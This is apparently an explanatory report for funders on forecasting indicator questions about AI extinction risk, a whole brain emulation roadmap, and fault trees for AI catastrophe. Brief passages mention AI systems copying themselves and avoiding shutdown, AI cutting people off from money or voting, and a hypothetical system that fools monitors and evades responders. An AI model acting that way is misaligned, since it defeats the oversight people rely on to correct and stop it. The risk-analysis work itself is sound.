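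The stars reflect the compilers' judgement, and no single ranking suits every reader. In the $20 million example, knowing the answer about takeoff for certain was worth between 9% and 32% of the budget, depending on what the funder already believed. The question about automation also poses a practical problem for that funder, who won't have the answer until AI has automated most work.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) see the same difficulty in forecasting tournaments. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they consider tournaments poorly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters therefore need indicator questions, which are questions with checkable answers that would shift someone's estimate of a larger risk.

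### Interviewing for indicators

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a systematic way to find such questions. Their target question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The experts were an atypical group, since 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%.

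Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the chance of extinction, then suggested events that could happen by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one, added detail and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, then repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram showing how each possible event would change the probability of the final outcome. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, even though the researchers had offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

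The interviewers and several colleagues then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. One expert, for example, worried about a "warning shot" in which AI effectively blacklists many people from some important part of life and the response is inadequate. They turned this into a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will cross any of several thresholds, such as cutting at least 1% of the population off from their assets for a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

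Anyone could check the answer to this question, but it is no longer quite what the expert was worried about, because it omits the condition about an inadequate response. The writers noted, for scale, that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, which is more than 1% of the British population if each account had a different owner. Automated fraud checks could therefore produce a "yes" if the freezes lasted long enough, without anything like the loss of control the expert had in mind.

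### How the study scored a question

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions by how far the answer to each would be expected to move a forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction. They call this "value of information", but unlike the quantity decision analysts calculate under that name, it doesn't involve a decision.

Write *U* for extinction and *c* for a "yes" to the indicator question. The forecaster supplies three probabilities: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), the chance of extinction if the answer is yes. The chance of extinction if the answer is no, P(U|not c), follows from these. The expected shift is then:

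Shift = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a new estimate *p* and an old estimate *q*:

D[p, q] = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has little room to move, so the raw shift would always be small for them. The researchers therefore divided it by the shift the forecaster would expect from learning for certain whether extinction will happen:

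Maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the "percentage of maximum value of information", which we can read as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that we would expect the answer to remove.

One superforecaster's answers to the question about frozen assets and voting show how this works. This person put extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a "yes" at only 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if it happened. A "no" must then lower the estimate to about 0.05%, since the two possibilities have to average out at 0.1%. The calculation is:

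- if yes: 0.005 × 0.3666 = 0.00183
- if no: 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00015
- expected shift: 0.00183 + 0.00015 = 0.00198
- maximum: 0.00791
- score: 0.00198 ÷ 0.00791 = 25%

The score is high for such an unlikely event because half of this forecaster's total probability of extinction lies in futures where it happens.

### Results

Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the probability of extinction below 1%, screened the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. In all, they scored 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts worried about AI scored smaller selections. The table shows some of the average scores.

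| Indicator question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting or movement | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
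| No AI is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Brain emulation | Platform | 0.23% | not asked |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant (p = .10).

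The ninefold advantage probably overstates what interviews add. The researchers chose most of the interview questions because they had done well in screening, often with the same eight people, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Two interview questions drawn at random from the lower half of the screening scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best platform questions. The average also depends heavily on one forecaster's 25% score. The other seven averaged about 0.5% on that question, and without the 25% score the advantage would be roughly sixfold.

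The study is even weaker as a ranking of individual questions. No difference between questions was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. The underlying estimates also changed. When seven of the superforecasters later considered combinations of four events, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey, mostly because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates.

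The experts, who put the probability of extinction at 17% on average, preferred different questions. The platform question about parity with human intelligence scored higher with them than most of the interview questions. If there were no aligned AI by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction by about half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that there would be no AI with general human-level ability.

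Finding these questions took more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and many hours of forecasting in a 17-month project. The researchers think one or two questions per interview would usually be more efficient. They reserve the full process for important topics with large research budgets.

### Two groups that barely moved

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would bring people with opposing views closer together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out what would settle the matter. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the project recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and through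 the wider effective altruism community.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and proposed questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, might change their minds. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar lack of movement in an earlier, larger tournament.

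Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. Answering one of the best questions with a 2030 deadline would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. A strong question for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and a "no" would reassure the concerned group.

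Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their probabilities were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

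It is unclear how much an outsider should infer from the stalemate. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on longer chains of reasoning, even if they dislike such arguments. Another replied that this was probably right, but that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to trust. The institute noted that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to narrow the gap much, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

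In other fields, adversarial collaborations seem to change more minds, at least by participants' own accounts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* classified scholars' answers about whether their beliefs or their adversary's had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% found it complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for disagreements about the year 2100.

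### Follow-up work and language models

The institute's collaboration has since appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, instead sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This sorting could help a funder, because more data may settle a factual or causal dispute but is unlikely to settle a moral one.

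Language models could reduce the work of finding questions, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested using them to generate or filter candidates. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes one trial, a session at a 2023 conference where half the participants wrote indicator questions and the other half scored them without knowing their source. The organisers had mixed in questions from a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained for the task, and these scored higher on average than the human ones. The trial was very small, and the model is now long out of date. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, report using AI to support a collaboration on an unrelated dispute.

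Even if questions were easy to generate, people would still have to choose between them. If they train or prompt a model to find questions whose answers would shift beliefs, they will get questions that are good by that measure.

### Shifting a belief and improving a choice

All these scores measure how far an answer would move an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but a funder needs to know how much the answer would improve their choice. Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and must choose between programme S, which protects AI models from theft, and programme T, which tests developers' own systems for dangerous behaviour. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

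If theft is the main danger, S would cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points and T by 0.1. If the main danger is developers' own systems, S would cut the risk by 0.1 points and T by 0.3. The funder considers the two equally likely, so S would cut the risk by 0.25 points on average and T by 0.20. Without research, the funder should choose S.

One question is whether revenue from AI will keep doubling every two years. The funder thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and would raise its estimate of the probability of extinction to 18% after a "yes" and lower it to 2% after a "no". By the institute's measure, this question scores 12%, about twice the superforecasters' top score. But if each programme removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is, S remains better than T after either answer, so learning the answer is worth nothing to this funder.

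The second question is whether theft or developers' own systems are the main danger. If the total risk is 10% either way, the answer would not change the estimated risk of extinction, so it scores zero by that measure. But the funder would know which programme to buy, which would raise the expected payoff from 0.25 points to 0.35. If returns are linear, it would be worth spending up to 29% of the budget to get an answer that was certain.

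The first question might matter a lot to a funder who could also pay for pandemic work that removes 0.20 points of existential risk whatever happens with AI. Without research, this funder would still choose S. If they learned that AI revenue would stop doubling, they would switch to the pandemic work, because S would then remove only 0.05 points.

| Question | Share of uncertainty about extinction removed | Value to a funder restricted to AI | Value to a funder who can also choose pandemics |
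|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI revenue keep doubling? | 12% | nothing | 23% of budget |
| Is theft or developers' own systems the main danger? | 0% | 29% of budget | 29% of budget |

The documentation for the Forecasting Research Institute's data includes a hypothetical case of the second kind. A forecaster called Eve thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but such an attack wouldn't change her 3% estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI. The question therefore scores zero, though someone deciding how much to spend on cyber defence would still want the answer.

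Indicators can also mislead a funder about causes. The experts in the conditional trees study would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk if the warning shot about money and voting occurred. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such an event might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in the adversarial collaboration, warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower the concerned group's estimate. An event can be evidence that AI is dangerous and also reduce the danger by prompting a response. A single conditional probability combines these two effects, but anyone choosing how to prepare for a warning shot needs to separate them.

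Belief scores have an advantage when a question has many possible users, because researchers can calculate them without knowing anyone's budget or options. They work reasonably well as a first filter for funders choosing between risks, where the size of each risk matters. For choices within one risk, they may screen out the most useful questions.

### From a worry to a question worth funding

The funder in the example might have started with only a vague worry that AI companies are careless. They could work towards a useful question as follows.

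1. **Write down the choice.** List the options, the date of the decision and what you would choose today. Here the funder must choose between S and T by the end of the year and would choose S.
2. **Find the point at which you would switch.** S and T are equally good if the chance that theft is the main danger is 40%. The funder starts at 50%, so only evidence that lowers this by more than 10 points can change the choice.
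3. **Look for evidence that could arrive in time.** An answer due in 2030 or 2050 won't help with this year's grant. An independent audit of security at leading AI companies might. Decide in advance which findings would count as good security, and check whether a company could meet that standard without being secure.
4. **Ask what each option would achieve after each result.** The chance of extinction after each result is not enough. The institute's current programme, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, includes forecasts that are conditional on policies, which are closer to what a funder needs.
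5. **Calculate the value and compare it with the cost.** Suppose good and bad audit results are equally likely, and would move the chance that theft is the main danger to 35% or 65%. After a good result the funder switches to T, which is then worth 0.23 points against 0.205 for S. The expected payoff before the audit rises from 0.25 to 0.2625, so the audit is worth up to about 5% of the budget, or $950,000 out of $20 million.

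If no possible result would make the funder switch, they should drop the question or go back to the first step and look for other options. The audit is worth much less than the 29% for a fully certain answer, but the funder can actually buy it before the end of the year.

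## Drawing up a technology roadmap for whole brain emulation

A technology roadmap breaks a future technology into the capabilities it would need, compares each with what engineers can do today, and estimates how long the gaps will take to close. Muehlhauser's 2012 list includes a roadmap for whole brain emulation among its finished works. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters learned very little about extinction risk from forecasting brain emulation, but a funder may still have to decide whether to speed up the technology.

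*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) built on a two-day workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft. They adopted Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs an untested technology should list its uncertainties and propose experiments to reduce them. Szabo thought nobody should rely on a design for an important decision without such a list.

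### Choosing a level of detail

A simulation only has to match a brain's outward results, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

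How much detail does an emulation need? Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels, from broad functional modules (level 1) down to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). In an informal poll, the workshop participants mostly settled on levels 4 to 6:

- **Level 4** models each neuron as a unit that fires or stays silent, together with the state of its connections.
- **Level 5** divides neurons into small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels in each.
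- **Level 6** adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters.

Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, while two others thought the first emulations might have to track the states and positions of proteins (levels 8 and 9). Coarser models need less computing power but more understanding, because modeling a brain region as one unit requires working out what that region does.

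The project depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where details below some level stop affecting behaviour. Computers have this property, so we can copy what a program does by copying its bits, without modelling the currents in the chip. If brains lack it, emulation is infeasible, and in 2008 nobody knew whether they had it. The roadmap therefore includes finding the right level as an early milestone, to be reached by emulating small pieces of nervous tissue at several levels and comparing the results.

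### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom then divide the work into three capabilities. Scanning means preserving a dead brain, slicing it and imaging the slices. Translation means turning the images into a model. Software has to trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimate how each one behaves. Simulation means running the model, along with enough of a simulated body and surroundings to keep it working.

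The participants' estimate for scanning shows how a roadmap quantifies a vague obstacle. For levels 4 to 6, they wanted images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> image points at that resolution, so an electron microscope that recorded a million points a second would need about 35 million years to scan one.

Sandberg and Bostrom supposed instead that 1,000 microscopes worked in parallel, each with 1,000 beams, and that only a tenth of the tissue needed the finest resolution. Scanning the remaining 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> points at 10<sup>12</sup> points a second would take about three and a half years. They thought a microscope with 1,000 beams could be built within ten years. A reader who doubts the total can identify which of these assumptions they disagree with.

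Sandberg and Bostrom also asked who would pay for each component. Computers improve because people buy them for other reasons. Microscopy and image processing depend on smaller research budgets. Hardly anyone outside the field needs machines that handle huge numbers of tissue blocks, or software that infers how a synapse works from a picture of it. They concluded that this specialised work most needed support and was the hardest to forecast. A funder could make the most difference there, since even a very large grant would barely affect the price of computers.

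### From computing demand to dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level by multiplying the number of things to model by the operations each needs per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, for example, they assumed 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, 1,000 operations and 10,000 steps, which gives 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. The table shows some of their results, with the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power.

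| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Firing neurons | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrical state of compartments | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Chemical concentrations | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |
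| 7. Proteins | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

The dates follow from how quickly computing gets cheaper. On the supercomputer trend, the processing power that a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, so we can reproduce the column with a short formula:

Year = 2008 + 3.7 × log<sub>10</sub>(operations per second ÷ 10<sup>15</sup>)

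For level 5, this gives 2008 + (3.7 × 7), or about 2034, within a year of the published figure. Ordinary computers improve tenfold every 6.4 years, so the same calculation for them, starting from 2023, gives 2068. A project with $1 billion to spend could buy a thousand times as much computing power, which brings the dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one.

Two entries look wrong. At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps, which multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not 10<sup>18</sup>. Correcting this would delay level 4 by four to six years. They support the 2008 date for level 3 by citing Roadrunner, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had just become fast enough. But it cost far more than $1 million, and each factor of ten in price moves every date in that column back by 3.7 years.

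These slips matter less than the choice of level and trend. Across the three levels that most participants favoured, the dates run from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. Their table supports this on the supercomputer trend. On the slower trend, only a project with about $1 billion could afford the hardware before mid-century, in 2049.

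The table also covers only one of the three capabilities, the one whose dates were easiest to calculate. Its dates show when someone could afford to run a human emulation, not when anyone will have a model to run, so 2033 is not the roadmap's forecast for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no comparable dates for reading the function of synapses from images, because nobody had a trend to extrapolate.

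### The roadmap against the field in 2025

By 2025, researchers had mapped all the connections in the brains of several adult fruit flies. They had also imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish several times, but were still correcting the maps made from those images. The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no computer model of any animal scored well on all the qualities an emulation would need.

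Mammals are much further off. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom described a near-term project to trace about a hundred neurons through 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex. By 2025, the largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covered one cubic millimetre and contained about 120,000 neurons. Teams were aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, but with much more complete maps than the 2008 project would have produced. The largest human sample was also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain with 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace than those of a young fish.

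Sandberg and Bostrom were right that interpreting images would hold the field back more than obtaining them. When they wrote, people traced cell membranes by hand at one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre would have taken more than a billion hours. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct it. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the result another $7–21 billion. Newer software makes far fewer errors. Zanichelli and colleagues think it has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome estimate would fall to around half a billion dollars.

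The 2008 roadmap also correctly identified the hardest problem. It describes estimating a model's parameters from images as the least understood step, and researchers still can't reliably infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections. This is true even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons and which biologists have had a neural map of since 1986. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often departed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

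The obvious remedy is to fit the model to recordings of neural activity, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever-larger brains to become feasible while recordings lag behind, because mapping uses a dead brain, which can stay under a microscope for years, unlike the living brain needed for recording.

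The roadmap was less accurate about computing. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the two factors most likely to hold back large simulations were processing power and money for scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which a single advanced chip can already deliver. The roadmap's figures imply 10<sup>15</sup> for a mouse at level 4 and 10<sup>19</sup> at level 5. Memory is now a tighter limit than processing power. The model would take up one to two terabytes and the chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing it would take four to seven chips. The connections between chips are another constraint. The roadmap lists memory and bandwidth as requirements but gives a number only for memory.

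Sandberg and Bostrom also underestimated how hard small animals would be to emulate. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to model *C. elegans*, started in 2011 and can reproduce basic crawling. It borrows many of its parameters from other species because biologists have directly measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds, but did not model the body or the senses.

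The 2008 roadmap's list of problems has held up better than its ranking of them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation would very likely have to include signalling chemicals that nobody had yet discovered, but they rated this a minor problem for implementation. By 2025, biologists had matched 461 pairs of signalling molecules and receptors in the worm alone, and most brain models still left such chemicals out.

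Researchers also do not yet know which level is detailed enough. Zanichelli and colleagues want them to settle this in worms, fish and flies by collecting data on the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individual animals. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, would use functional tests to guide decisions about which details to keep. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

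### Should anyone speed it up?

Whether we should want emulation sooner is a separate question from how far away it is. People worried about AI hoped that emulation would be a safer route to advanced machine intelligence. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the vast majority of participants took this view in an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop. She suggests that we already know a good deal about human psychology, so we could choose carefully whom to emulate and design institutions that give emulations reasons to cooperate. As software, emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor less humanlike AI.

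This poll is compatible with the 2011 workshop's warning that faster progress in emulation would probably increase the risk from AI. Someone can believe that the world would be safer if emulation came first and still expect a push for emulation to produce something else first.

Research toward whole brain emulation could instead lead to AI that borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't reach emulation without first understanding parts of the brain. If that partial understanding isn't powerful, emulation is still far off, but if it is, AI developers will probably use it to build more capable systems long before anyone finishes an emulation.

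The strength of this argument depends on how much emulation requires understanding the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could in principle copy a brain from a complete list of its parts and the rules by which they interact, without learning how they produce intelligence. Such a project would give AI developers little they could use. But Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that some functional understanding would be unavoidable, and that a good simulation of the brain's learning rules might itself help AI. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a strategy that relies on learning how structure produces function and which details matter, which is closer to the kind of knowledge AI developers could use. But developers may have little use for it if their current methods keep working.

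Randal Koene took the opposing side because he thought emulation safer than trying to design safe AI. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) assumes a world of constant competition and natural selection, where a thinking being most needs goals that favour its own survival. He concludes that human minds should move to other kinds of hardware so that they can compete. Koene founded Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, so his enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the argument has some force if safe AI is very hard to design. However, competition also works against his plan, because firms under pressure to keep up will use any fragment of brain research that gives them an advantage rather than wait for the complete emulation.

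The general policy behind this debate is differential technological development, trying to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up the protective ones and slowing the dangerous ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) recommended a version of it for AI. Under this policy, a funder needs to know which technologies emulation would arrive before and whether their money would change that, rather than whether emulation is good.

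### Two transitions or one

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that humanity would still have to get through the arrival of advanced AI if emulation came first. It would then probably face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and later to AI, instead of the one it would face if AI came first.

Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that AI carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries an 8% risk, and if humanity survives that, AI carries a 15% risk when it arrives later. The chance of surviving both is 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.782, so the total risk is 21.8%. Developing emulation first is therefore slightly riskier than developing AI first, even though emulation is much safer than AI and makes AI safer when it arrives.

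We can find how low the later risk would have to be. Write *a* for the risk if AI comes first, *e* for the risk from emulation and *r* for the later risk from AI. Emulation first is safer only if:

r < (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here the threshold is 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 13%, so having emulations first has to cut the risk from AI by more than a third, from 20% to below 13%. If emulation itself carried a 4% risk, the threshold would be about 17%, and the 15% in the example would be low enough. If it carried a 12% risk, the threshold would be about 9%.

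So far this compares two orders of arrival, but a funder can't simply choose the order. Suppose the later risk from AI is 10%, so that the total with emulation first is 17.2%, which is 2.8 points better than AI first. Suppose also that a funding push would make it 10 percentage points more likely that emulation comes first, but would also make it 5 points more likely that brain-inspired AI comes first. Both increases are at the expense of ordinary AI. If brain-inspired AI carries a 30% risk, because people understand it poorly and have had less time to prepare, then the push changes the total risk as follows:

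- more chance of emulation first: 0.10 × 2.8 = 0.28 points less risk
- more chance of brain-inspired AI first: 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 points more risk

The push raises the total risk by 0.22 points, even though emulation first would be the safer order. The total would stay the same if the push made brain-inspired AI 2.8 points more likely instead of 5. With numbers like these, the 2009 participants could be right about which order to hope for, and the 2011 participants could also be right about what to fund.

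### What the roadmap adds to this calculation

A roadmap is most useful for estimating how likely emulation is to arrive before AI. If human emulation needs level 6 and decades of work on scanning, while AI is likely to arrive within ten years, then no plausible grant will make emulation arrive first. Pushing for emulation would then have almost no potential benefit, but would still risk advancing AI research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that relies mainly on the 2025 report, asks how soon emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence before asking whether it would help.

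The breakdown into components also gives a funder more options than speeding up or slowing down the whole field. Someone worried about brain-inspired AI could pay for better microscopes and methods of preserving tissue but not for research into how the cortex learns. This may help less than it appears to, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect neural function to be a harder problem than scanning. A funder who supports only the safer parts may end up with detailed brain scans that nobody can turn into a working emulation.

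A roadmap also provides indirect evidence about the 8%. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that the danger depends partly on which capability matures last. If computing power comes last, people will see emulated insects, then mice, then larger mammals, and will have time to prepare. If the last obstacle is interpreting scans or modelling neurons, powerful computers will already exist, and a small project could move quickly from simple animals to humans. The 2025 findings put the field closer to the second situation, since processing power is ahead of the data. A shortage of scanning capacity would slow progress again, because someone would have to pay for the machines.

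An analyst can't get estimates of the three risks from the roadmap. The 2007 workshop deliberately left out the social and economic consequences of emulation, and the 2025 report also leaves out ethical and social questions. To estimate the 8%, an analyst would need to consider what people might do with minds they can copy and delete. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for one another would be far more productive than ordinary individuals, and could coordinate political action without formal legal methods. That might make emulations easier to govern or much harder to resist, and we couldn't determine which by estimating scanning speed.

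The later risk from AI is even harder to estimate because it depends on whether emulations would use their extra time to make AI safe or to build it faster. In the example, lowering the estimate of this risk from 15% to 10% reverses the preferred order, so a funder would gain more from evidence about the risk than from a more precise date for level 5.

### When to commission a roadmap

A roadmap suits whole brain emulation because researchers know the main steps, even if they can't yet perform all of them. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation with AI, where they saw no clear way to measure how far off success was. Where nobody can list the steps, analysts need other tools, such as economic models of self-improving AI. Before paying for a roadmap, a funder could ask two or three specialists to list the steps separately. If their lists have little in common, the field isn't ready for a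 roadmap.

Progress on each step should also be measurable. We can check the 2008 roadmap against where the field stood in 2025 because the cost of mapping a neuron, the share of a brain that researchers can record and the volume of tissue they have reconstructed all have units. A step such as "understanding the cortex" has no unit, so we can't check it in this way. A good commission would require a current value for every step and, following Szabo's rule, a result that would show the authors to be wrong. Where a step has no trend, the authors should leave its date blank and not substitute the date for another step.

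Finally, someone must be able to act on the answer. This is easier in emulation than in most fields. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, so a single foundation could noticeably change its speed or direction. But it is much more doubtful now than in 2008 that a foundation could change whether emulation or AI arrives first.

Before commissioning anything, a funder can check whether a roadmap could change their decision by putting their own guesses for *a* and *e* into the formula above. Suppose the threshold comes out at 13% and they can't believe that emulations would bring the later risk from AI close to that low. Then they have no reason to speed up emulation, whatever date the experts predict, and should pay for a roadmap only if they would consider trying to slow emulation down.

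## Modelling the routes from AI development to catastrophe

The comparison between emulation and AI required an estimate of how likely each is to end in catastrophe, which a technology roadmap can't provide. Analysts often make such estimates with a pathway model, a diagram or calculation that breaks a catastrophe into the events that would have to occur. Engineers did this for nuclear reactors in a well-known 1975 safety study, because they had almost no meltdowns to count but knew how often pumps and valves fail.

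### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. Logic gates connect the events. If an AND gate joins two events, both have to happen, whereas with an OR gate either is enough. The probabilities combine as follows:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened
- OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), if A and B are independent

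Engineers also use event trees, which run forwards from an initial failure through the success or failure of each safeguard (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

Here is a small fault tree with invented numbers. A dangerous AI system could start operating because a developer releases it by mistake (20%) or because thieves steal a model and remove its safeguards (10%). It causes a catastrophe only if monitors then miss the problem (30%) and responders fail to stop it (50%).

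- A dangerous system starts operating: 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%
- Catastrophe: 0.28 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.2%

The 50% must be the chance that responders fail *given* that monitors have missed the problem. A system that can fool monitors may also be good at evading responders. If that chance is 80% rather than 50%, the total rises to 6.7%.

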